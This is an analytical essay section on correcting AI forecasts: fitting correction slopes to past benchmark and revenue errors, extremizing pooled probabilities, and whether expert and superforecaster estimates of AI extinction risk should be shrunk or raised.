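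Scoring will do little to narrow that range soon. Davidson's forecast for 2036 won't resolve for ten years, and will then provide only one outcome. If AGI hasn't arrived, a forecast of 4% will get a Brier score of 0.002 and one of 8% will get 0.006, a difference far too small to show which was better. Other technologies offer an earlier test. As a check on the method, Davidson assumed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. We can count the arrivals in 2030, but if the true expectation is 0.5 and the arrivals are independent, there is about a 60% chance of seeing none, and only two or more would be much of a surprise.

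## What correction do the past errors imply?

No single correction fits the errors that forecasters have made about AI so far. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts mostly underestimated changes in benchmarks and revenue, but greatly overestimated the change in public concern. The AI 2027 scenario was somewhat too fast overall. Any correction based on so few questions is very uncertain. Averaging a group's forecasts can also leave probabilities too close to 50%, even when everyone in the group is well calibrated.

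### Correction slopes from one survey

Estimating a correction slope requires an anchor, a forecast and an outcome for each question, and the AI Digest survey has all three. With the starting value as the anchor, the forecast's distance from it is the gain the median respondent expected. The table shows this gain in percentage points for the four benchmarks scored as percentages. The last two columns use starting values updated after OpenAI's o3.

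| Benchmark | Expected gain | Actual gain | Expected gain after o3 | Actual gain after o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 25.9 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | 27 | 47 | 27 | 47 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 38 | 38.7 | 16 | 16.7 |

For a line through the origin, the slope is

**β = sum of (expected gain × actual gain) / sum of (expected gain)²**

The slope is 1.17 with the original starting values and 1.35 with the updated ones. In log odds, which allow for the ceiling at 100%, the slopes are 1.06 and 1.28. All four are above 1, so the medians should have been a little further from the starting values.

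Shrinking the median forecasts would have increased their error more than stretching them would have reduced it. The medians had a root-mean-square error of 12.3 points. Stretching them by the best multiplier, chosen with hindsight, would have reduced that only to 10.9, while moving each forecast halfway back to its starting value would have roughly doubled it to 25.1.

The exact slope means very little, though. Leaving out Cybench lowers the two estimates to 1.06 and 1.19. Both estimates also assume that the line passes through the origin, which four points can't support. With a free intercept, the slope is −0.4 for the original starting values and 2.0 for the updated ones. Taken literally, the negative slope would mean that AI improved less on the benchmarks where respondents expected more improvement.

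The usual formula for a line through the origin gives standard errors of about 0.2. With four observations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.8 for the original starting values and 0.7 to 2.0 for the updated ones. Those ranges include both a substantial shrinkage and nearly a doubling. They are still too narrow, because the formula assumes independent errors and the same few labs produced most of the top scores. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, four of them would provide as much information about the average error as 1.6 independent ones. All four outcomes also come from 2025. If that year was unusually good for AI as a whole, it raised all four scores, and the scatter among them wouldn't show it.

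Revenue needed a larger correction. It tends to grow by multiplication, so a log scale suits it best. On that scale, actual growth was 1.52 times the forecast growth using the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, and 1.70 times using the corrected figure of $6.4 billion. Halving the forecast growth on the log scale, from the survey's starting figure, would have lowered the forecast from $16 billion to $8.7 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

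For public concern, the ratio was between 0.11 and 0.15, depending on which months of 2024 are used for the starting value. Respondents should have predicted only about an eighth of the rise they did. A forecast of no change would have been very accurate for public concern but very inaccurate for revenue, even though the same people answered both questions in the same survey.

Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. Epoch AI found that 87% of these contained the actual SWE-bench Verified score and 70% the Cybench score, but only 58% contained the revenue figure. These shares are not a proper test of calibration, since one surprising outcome can fall outside many people's ranges at once. But they suggest that the error in the median mattered most for revenue, where many people's ranges missed the actual figure.

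### Different forecasters need different corrections

Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, which can serve as a correction slope anchored at the scenario's publication date. Moving the scenario partway toward slower forecasters would therefore have helped. Suppose a crowd expected events to move at 40% of the scenario's pace, roughly what Eli Lifland's own median implied. The best forecast would be between a sixth and a half of the way from the scenario to the crowd. Adopting the crowd's forecast outright would have been worse than leaving the scenario alone. Revenue is an exception, because even AI 2027's forecast was too low.

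The median expert forecasts from the LEAP panel needed the opposite correction. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), GPT-5.2's score in December 2025 was already 3.6 times as far from the starting point as the median forecast for 2026. Shrinking that forecast halfway toward no change would have lowered it from 14% to about 10%. The 3.6 figure is unreliable because the score is based on only 15 problems, but the forecast was clearly too low.

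An individual forecast and a group median can also need opposite corrections on the same question. Suppose a benchmark score is 40, the group median forecast for next year is 60, and one member forecasts 80. Suppose also that, based on past data, the group's expected gains should be multiplied by 1.2 and a member's difference from the group median by 0.3. The corrected group forecast is 40 + 1.2 × 20 = 64, four points higher than before, and the member's is 64 + 0.3 × 20 = 70, ten points lower.

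The gain in accuracy from taking the median in the 2022 tournament supports moving individual forecasts toward the group median, but it isn't evidence about whether or how to adjust the median itself.

### Why averaging can leave probabilities too moderate

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a simple example. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly says that the chance that the coin is two-headed is 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips.

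Before any flips, the odds that a coin is two-headed are 1 to 1. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair coin to land heads, so each head doubles the odds, first to 2 to 1 and then to 4 to 1. If two forecasters each see one head, averaging their forecasts gives 2 to 1 whether they saw the same flip or different flips. If they saw different flips, the correct odds are 4 to 1, so their average log odds need to be multiplied by 2.

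The correct multiplier can vary even when forecasters are known to have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) includes an example in which forecasters predict the next flip of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A forecaster who has seen one head says 2/3 here too. But if two forecasters have each seen a different flip land heads, the correct forecast is 3/4, so the multiplier is about 1.6 instead of 2. The stated forecasts are the same in both examples, so they aren't enough on their own to determine the correct adjustment.

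Random errors also tend to pull an average of probabilities toward the middle when the right answer is near 0% or 100%, because probabilities can't go past those limits. Satopää and colleagues credit this point to 2014 work by Jonathan Baron and others. Suppose the right probability is 95% and two forecasters make equal and opposite errors of 1.5 in log odds, giving forecasts of 98.8% and 80.9%. Those probabilities average 90%, but averaging their log odds gives back 95%.

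### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues analysed four years of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to find out which of these effects matters in practice. Their model splits error into bias, lack of information and noise. In the model, an event happens if the sum of all the relevant signals in the world is positive. Each forecaster adds up some of those signals, along with some irrelevant ones mistaken for evidence. Bias shifts the forecaster's sum in the same direction across questions. Information is the covariance between the forecaster's sum and the true sum. Noise is the variance left in the forecaster's sum after subtracting that covariance.

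The model shows why the same people can need shrinking individually and stretching as a group. Without bias, and with 50% as the anchor, the best multiplier for the average sum of N similar forecasters is

**information / [(information + noise) / N + (1 − 1/N) × shared part]**

The shared part is the covariance between two forecasters' sums, and includes any signals they have in common, relevant or not. For one forecaster, the formula reduces to the shrinkage rule, information / (information + noise). Suppose each forecaster has information of 0.3 and noise of 0.2.

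| Forecast | Shared part | Best multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | – | 0.60 |
| Average of 100, half of the information shared | 0.15 | 1.95 |
| Average of 100, nearly all of the information shared | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| Average of 100, nearly all of the information and all of the noise shared | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Turning the sums back into probabilities makes the multipliers above 1 larger and those below 1 smaller. A large group's forecast therefore needs stretching if the members have different information, little correction if they have the same information but make separate mistakes, and shrinking if they make the same mistakes.

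For untrained tournament forecasters predicting 30 days ahead, averaging forecasts reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net gain was about 0.05. Averaging on a scale without fixed ends, similar to log odds, avoided almost all of that 0.02 loss. Prediction markets reduced both noise and bias and increased information, probably because traders can profit from information that others lack.

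No method clearly beat a simple average of superforecasters' forecasts, except shortly before the outcome. They worked in teams and shared what they knew, so most of their remaining disagreement was probably noise. Satopää and colleagues also found that forecasters held less private information about distant events, so there was less to recover by combining their forecasts.

Most AI forecasters probably resemble those teams more than strangers with separate evidence. They read the same benchmark results and METR graphs, and participants in the 2022 tournament debated each other for months. Some still know things others don't, such as researchers who have used a lab's unreleased models. But large disagreements about public benchmarks are more likely to reflect different interpretations than different facts.

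### Stretching a pooled probability

The usual method averages the forecasters' log odds and multiplies the average's distance from an anchor by a factor d:

**corrected log odds = anchor log odds + d × (average log odds − anchor log odds)**

Many forecasters use an anchor of 50%, which has log odds of zero. An average forecast of 80% has log odds of 1.39. Multiplying this by d = 1.73 gives corrected log odds of 2.40, or a probability of 92%.

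*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derives a formula with one adjustable parameter and tests it on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The formula was more accurate than several widely used methods. But a parameter value chosen after the outcomes are known can fit chance features of one set of questions, so a theoretical reason to prefer a particular value would be useful.

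*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) takes an extremizing factor from a result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. They imagined an opponent who distributes information among the experts to make the combined forecast as bad as possible. They also assumed that extra experts bring diminishing returns. In that worst case, the best factor for a large group approaches √3, or about 1.73. Their result concerned estimates of quantities, and Sevilla applied it to log odds without proving that it carries over.

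It worked well on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. These Brier scores give more weight to recent forecasts:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average log odds, no stretching | 0.116 |
| Stretched from 50%, factor fitted to the data (1.55) | 0.111 |
| Stretched from 50%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 |
| Stretched from 36%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 |

The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved yes. Sevilla notes that using it was slightly unfair, because nobody knew the exact share in advance, but the share seems to have been fairly stable over time. Changing the anchor helped as much as stretching from 50% had.

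The choice of anchor can also reverse the direction of the correction. Stretching an average forecast of 40% away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 lowers it to 33%, while stretching it away from 36% raises it to 43%. For a question about AI, the share of ordinary forecasting questions that resolve yes may be a poor anchor too. Alex Mennen, commenting on Sevilla's post, suggested using the forecasts of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject as the anchor. LEAP surveys the public as well as experts, so it could test a version of this idea, though it would first have to check that the public is calibrated.

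### When stretching backfires

Stretching helps only if the group is on the right side of the anchor. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. Stretching 5% away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 would have lowered the forecast to 0.6% and worsened its log score from 3.0 to 5.1. With an anchor of 1%, the same factor would have raised the forecast to 15%.

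In the AI Digest survey, a smaller test, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for several dangerous capabilities during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose. Stretching these forecasts away from 50% by a factor of 1.73 moves them to 67%, 74% and 19%. The first two improve, but the average Brier score worsens from 0.258 to 0.278 because the third was on the wrong side of 50%. Three related questions are too few to show whether stretching helps in general, and on a larger set of AI questions, Metaculus's reweighted and stretched forecast beat the community median.

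The amount of disagreement within a group may help to decide how much to stretch. A researcher who helped derive the √3 result suspected, in a comment on Sevilla's post, that groups whose members agree closely should stretch less, because their information probably overlaps more. Wide disagreement is harder to interpret, because it could mean that people hold different evidence or that they are guessing.

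### Recalibration

A forecaster can fit an intercept and slope to past questions, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did, and apply them to new questions instead of taking the factor from theory. Forecasters call this recalibration and usually do it on log odds.

The order of recalibrating and averaging forecasts can matter. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) found that the best of its simpler methods recalibrated each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log odds. This method's Brier score was 26.7% better than simple averaging's, and it did better on 86% of individual problems. However, fitting such a correction takes many resolved questions.

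Satopää and colleagues tested recalibration on group forecasts by leaving out one question at a time and fitting the line to the rest. When they combined it with weights for accuracy and recency, recalibration accounted for almost all of the reduction in bias. But on forecasts made long before the outcome, it sometimes added noise, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the past data. Long-range AI forecasts have far fewer past outcomes to learn from, so this problem would be worse for them.

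Automated forecasting systems now use similar corrections. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for evidence, runs several AI forecasters independently, and has another AI reconcile their forecasts. It then stretches the result by a factor of √3 to correct for language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, the best factor in hindsight would have been 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for superforecasters. The developers kept √3 because a factor fitted to one benchmark might not work elsewhere.

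A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same factor to another system, the average forecasts of a group of AI models, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Some of the forecasts also became less consistent. For example, if a system gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, the two add up to 110%, and stretching both by √3 raises the total to 114%. In the experiment, the squared error on a consistency test of this kind rose by 61%.

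Newer models may hedge less, or the averaging in the later system may have needed less correction. The systems and questions differed, so we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right. The loss was under 2%, but a developer who had copied the factor because it worked in 2025 would have made the forecasts slightly worse.

### Does a correction carry forward?

A correction fitted to old forecasts helps with new ones only if the forecasters keep making the same mistake, and Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contests show that the mistake can change quickly. Correcting the Hypermind forecasters' first miss on MATH would have required multiplying their predicted gain by 7.6. Applying that multiplier to the gain Steinhardt himself expected over the following year gives an impossible score of 223%, and doing the same calculation on log odds gives 98%. The actual score was 69.6%, slightly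 below his forecast of 73%, so his predicted gain needed to shrink slightly.

After seeing large misses on both MATH and MMLU in the first year, the Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH in their second round but were again far too low on MMLU. A correction based on the first year's errors would have improved their MMLU forecast but made their MATH forecast worse.

Earnings forecasts show a similar change over a longer period. Frank and colleagues compared 173 analysts with technical degrees with 685 others. Before 2013, the technical analysts' revisions showed almost no predictable error, while the others revised too little when news arrived. After 2013, when machine-learning software had become easy to use, the technical analysts began to revise too much, and the others changed only modestly. A correction fitted to the technical analysts' earlier forecasts would not have fixed their later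 overreaction.

The error also depended on how far ahead the forecasts looked. At one year, human analysts revised their forecasts too little, while the machine-learning algorithms made almost no predictable error. At two years, the analysts' error was near zero and the algorithms revised far too much. Most resolved forecasts about AI cover one or two years, so we can't learn much from their errors about a forecast for 2040.

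Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped placing his forecasts halfway between the old and new trends. If so, adjusting his newer forecasts for his earlier errors would correct the same mistake twice. For example, METR's record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours at the start of the survey, and the LEAP experts forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, while Todd forecast 6. Applying a slope of 1.35 to the forecast growth on a log scale would raise the experts' forecast to 4.5 hours and Todd's to 9.7, which is above his own range of about 5 to 9. The experts' forecast probably needs some such adjustment, but there is much less reason to change Todd's.

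Alexander writes that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. If that continues, a modest upward correction will keep improving the typical forecast. The direction of the error has been more stable than its size, at least for benchmarks.

Extending the correction to other subjects would be risky. Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people who earned their reputations by forecasting AI capabilities have a worse record on politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will go. The AI Digest results are consistent with this on the one question about public opinion, where applying the benchmark slope would have raised a forecast that was already about three times too high.

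A slope estimated from a short record is noisy, so it can be shrunk toward 1, the slope that implies no correction. Suppose the true slopes of similar groups vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the AI Digest slope of 1.35 has a standard error of 0.4 after allowing for correlated questions. The shrinkage formula then keeps 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16), or 36%, of the distance from 1. This gives a slope of about 1.13, which turns a forecast gain of 20 points into 22.6. Both the 0.3 and the 0.4 are guesses, but any reasonable values would bring the slope closer to 1.

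Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023) studied a related technique in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts' "Classical" Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*. They shrank the weights that analysts assign to experts based on test questions, moving the least reliable weights most. In theory this should have improved the combined forecasts, but only two of their 51 studies had enough data for a proper check, and the results were inconclusive. They still recommend the technique when there are few test questions. AI forecasts also have few, so a small correction that forecasters recheck each year is easier to defend than a large one based on the errors of 2022.

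## Should estimates of catastrophic risk be regressed?

Nobody can fit a correction slope to forecasts of human extinction, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. Any adjustment has to rest on an argument about the kind of errors forecasters make, and some of those arguments support raising the estimates while others support lowering them. The case for moving one person's estimate toward that of a broad group is good, but the case for moving the whole group's estimate toward zero is weak.

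### What the tournament's participants predicted

The most carefully prepared estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated for months. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median estimates for all causes combined, and Hadshar reports those for AI.

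| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last two rows are about 30 AI specialists. Their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). The specialists also disagreed with one another, and the middle half of their estimates for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

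### Why track records don't settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant, so people who forecast well in the short run were about as likely to be worried as people who forecast badly. Short-run accuracy therefore gives little reason to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, even though superforecasters have the best general records and the experts gave more probability to the AI benchmark results that occurred.

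Skill may still be relevant, because accuracy over 38 questions is a noisy measure of it, and noise shrinks correlations toward zero. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, and 169 participants are too few to distinguish that from zero.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If the more and less worried participants expect much the same thing in 2024, the results for 2024 can't show which group is right about 2100.

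The tournament also measured skill by how well people predicted one another's forecasts, and this measure supports low estimates. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. But that top fifth included only five AI experts. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

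Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any track record could help, because overestimating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster is better using the log score, and a trillion using the Brier score.

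Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events, so luck obscures the difference between them. A test limited to rare events would work much faster. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. It is harder to find 300 events similar enough to human extinction for the test to be relevant.

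### The scale changes the answer

Suppose someone decides to give the two groups equal weight. The ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%. Averaging their log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.1%:

**√(0.0309 × 0.00381) = 0.0109, or a probability of 1.1%**

The difference is modest because the two estimates are only a factor of eight apart. If one forecaster says 10% and another says one in a million, the ordinary average is 5% and the average in log odds is 0.03%, about 150 times lower.

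The right choice depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one has the right picture of the world and the other doesn't, and each is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the ordinary average of their forecasts. If both start from the same picture and make random errors in log odds, averaging the log odds reduces those errors more. The dispute about AI looks more like the first case, since four months of argument hardly moved either side. That favours 1.7% over 1.1%, though it assumes the two groups are equally likely to be right.

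The scale matters even more for the AI researchers in the ESPAI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered the survey's general question on extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Averaging log odds doesn't work here, because 0% has log odds of minus infinity, so a single answer of 0% would make the group's estimate zero.

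### What should the anchor be?

The table moves the AI experts' 3% halfway toward several possible anchors.

| Anchor | Halfway in percentage points | Halfway in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5% | 0% |
| Superforecasters' estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons, 0.074% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters' estimate for extinction from AI, 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Surveyed AI researchers' median, 5% | 4% | 3.9% |
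| Even odds | 26.5% | 15% |

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for an anchor of zero, because nobody would be alive to record a human extinction and the past contains no AI more capable than people. Even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Part of the dispute is therefore about when a catastrophe might happen, which an anchor of zero leaves out.

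Other technologies don't provide a measured rate either. The 0.074% for nuclear weapons is also a forecast of something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor mention asteroid impacts as one extinction risk that can be estimated on a solid basis. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, but there is no comparable record of small AI takeovers.

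The public's estimates are an even less stable anchor. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in …") instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wondered whether experts would also give far lower numbers in that format. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would turn an estimate of 1% into 0.001%.

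Other forecasters' estimates are a more reasonable anchor, but they differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about three percentage points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total at one in six, including ten percentage points from AI, and the leaders of several AI companies have given figures of about 10% to 25%. Shrinking toward the superforecasters would lower an expert's estimate, but superforecasters following the same advice would raise theirs toward Metaculus.

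AI models' estimates aren't a neutral anchor either. Kauk put the ESPAI question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers were similar, but the models had probably learned the number from the same people whose estimates are in dispute, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasts.

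### The case for shrinking

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. Suppose that 70% of all potential researchers put the risk at 1% and the other 30% put it at 20%. If the more worried group is four times as likely to enter the field, they make up 63% of it. The median estimate then rises from 1% to 20% and the mean from 6.7% to 13%, although nobody has changed their mind. Surveying more people in the field wouldn't correct this, because the same selection effect would apply to them.

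The filter can be strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly altered version of the ESPAI question to survey the audience at a Harvard event on the subject.

Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The different wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of that gap, but self-selection probably contributed too, because people who consider a topic unimportant are unlikely to spend an evening on it.

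Selection is hard to distinguish from knowledge, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Worried people may read more about safety, or reading about it may give people good reasons to worry. The first explanation supports lowering the specialists' estimates, and the second supports raising everyone else's.

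The tournament provides better evidence that general temperament affects these numbers. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which have little in common with AI technically. If part of someone's estimate reflects how dangerous they think the world is in general, it makes sense to move that estimate toward the group's.

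Wording also affects the estimates. In the ESPAI, a second group of respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives their median as 10%, twice the 5% for the general question. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't exceed the total, and the higher estimate seems to come from the more vivid description.

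The definition of a catastrophe affects estimates even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose definition required the deaths of a tenth of humanity, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%.

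Another argument for shrinking estimates applies even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten possible causes of extinction each have a true chance of 1%, and estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will then be around 5%, and anyone who singles out that cause will overestimate its risk. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006 and proposed shrinking the estimates before comparing them.

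The superforecasters gave AI the highest extinction estimate of any single cause, so the optimizer's curse may apply to it. But by the same reasoning, the lowest estimates should be raised. The cause that looks least dangerous of the ten will have an estimate of around 0.2%, a fifth of the true risk. The curse is therefore a reason to move the AI estimate toward those for comparable risks, if anyone can identify them, but not to cut all risk estimates.

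In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument about donations. Calculations of how much good a gift will do often depend on guesses, so he argued that donors should combine them with their prior view of what gifts usually achieve, and give a calculation less weight the rougher it is. On this view, an astonishing result based on guesswork should hardly change a donor's mind.

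Regression is easier to justify for estimates of a donation's value than for estimates of the probability of extinction. The value of a gift to AI safety depends on the chance of a catastrophe, the harm it would do and how much the gift would reduce that chance. If the estimates of these three factors have equal and independent errors on a log scale, their product has three times the error variance of each one. Donors can also form a prior from the results of past charities, while forecasters of extinction have no such record.

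### The case against shrinking

The superforecasters' caution has led them to underestimate AI progress. If it also lowered their estimates of extinction risk, shrinking those estimates toward zero would push them further in the wrong direction.

A survey after the tournament helps estimate how much this matters, because it asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. If all the risk came from AGI arriving by 2070, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by then. Someone who accepts their 1% estimate but thinks AGI by 2070 is 80% likely should put the risk of extinction at 0.8%. The same probability would raise the experts' estimate to 4.8%.

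These calculations are rough, because they treat medians as one person's beliefs, and the later survey asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. They still suggest that faster progress justifies a substantial increase in the superforecasters' estimate, though the experts' estimate would remain six times as high even if everyone became certain of AGI by 2070.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, found a similar pattern. Participants first considered whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. When told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

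The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences of advanced AI. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume much faster AI progress raised their estimates but didn't close the gap. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly can therefore correct a forecaster's dates without settling what they think advanced AI would do. In the tournament, the debate about what it would do centered on questions such as whether an AI would have any reason to make the effort to kill people in remote places, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

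### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar cases or a tested theory, and that neither exists for human extinction from AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely: the highest quarter from AI experts are at least 100 times the lowest quarter from superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a better justification than a guess. They don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts.

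They also list reasons why the estimates may be too high, including selection and the log score. Under the log score, the penalty when an event happens grows without limit as the probability the forecaster gave it approaches zero, so a forecaster who is unsure will choose the upper part of their range. But this isn't necessarily an error. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, an honest forecaster should report the average, about 0.5%, which is well above the middle of the range on a log scale.

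Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates may be too low. They argue that advocates of restrictive policies bear the burden of proof and rely on high estimates. This argument is about who must justify a policy, so it can't show that the risk is small. An estimate corrected only for upward errors will be biased downward.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if the probabilities are unreliable, they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. The reader replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high.

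Declining to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a decision can imply one. Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. The policy pays for itself if the chance of the catastrophe is above

**$50 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.5%**

The superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe are both above that threshold, so the policy would be worthwhile on either estimate, even if both were halved. If the policy cost $500 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and the policy would be worthwhile only on the experts' estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that nobody knows whether the policy would cut the risk by a tenth or increase it. In that case the main uncertainty is the policy's effect, which shrinking the estimated probability of catastrophe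 wouldn't resolve.

The tournament's participants made a similar decision. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among extinction risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of the danger differed eightfold.

Another reader pointed out that an estimate of AI risk normally includes whatever people are expected to do about it, which complicates any correction. Someone might say 1% because they expect governments and companies to take strong precautions. It would be circular to use that 1% to argue against precautions, or to shrink it toward an estimate that assumes none.

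### The nearest questions with answers

Some questions about dangerous capabilities have been resolved, and these are the closest thing to a track record on risk. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it. A model counted as high if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training create a known one. Epoch AI found that many respondents doubted models could do the first and underestimated how much they could help non-experts.

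But the question was really about a decision by OpenAI. The company first applied the high rating to ChatGPT agent, a tool that operates a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT agent system card* described the rating as a precaution and said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5* system card repeated the explanation. A respondent could have been right about what the models could do in mid-2025 and still have lost points for not anticipating OpenAI's caution.

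A study of biological risk tested forecasts of capability more directly. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

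That mistake doesn't mean the true risk was 1.5%. A later panel of 77 superforecasters and specialists, surveyed after o3 passed the test, again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The people and the exact definition were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that o3's passing the test worried forecasters less than the earlier group had expected.

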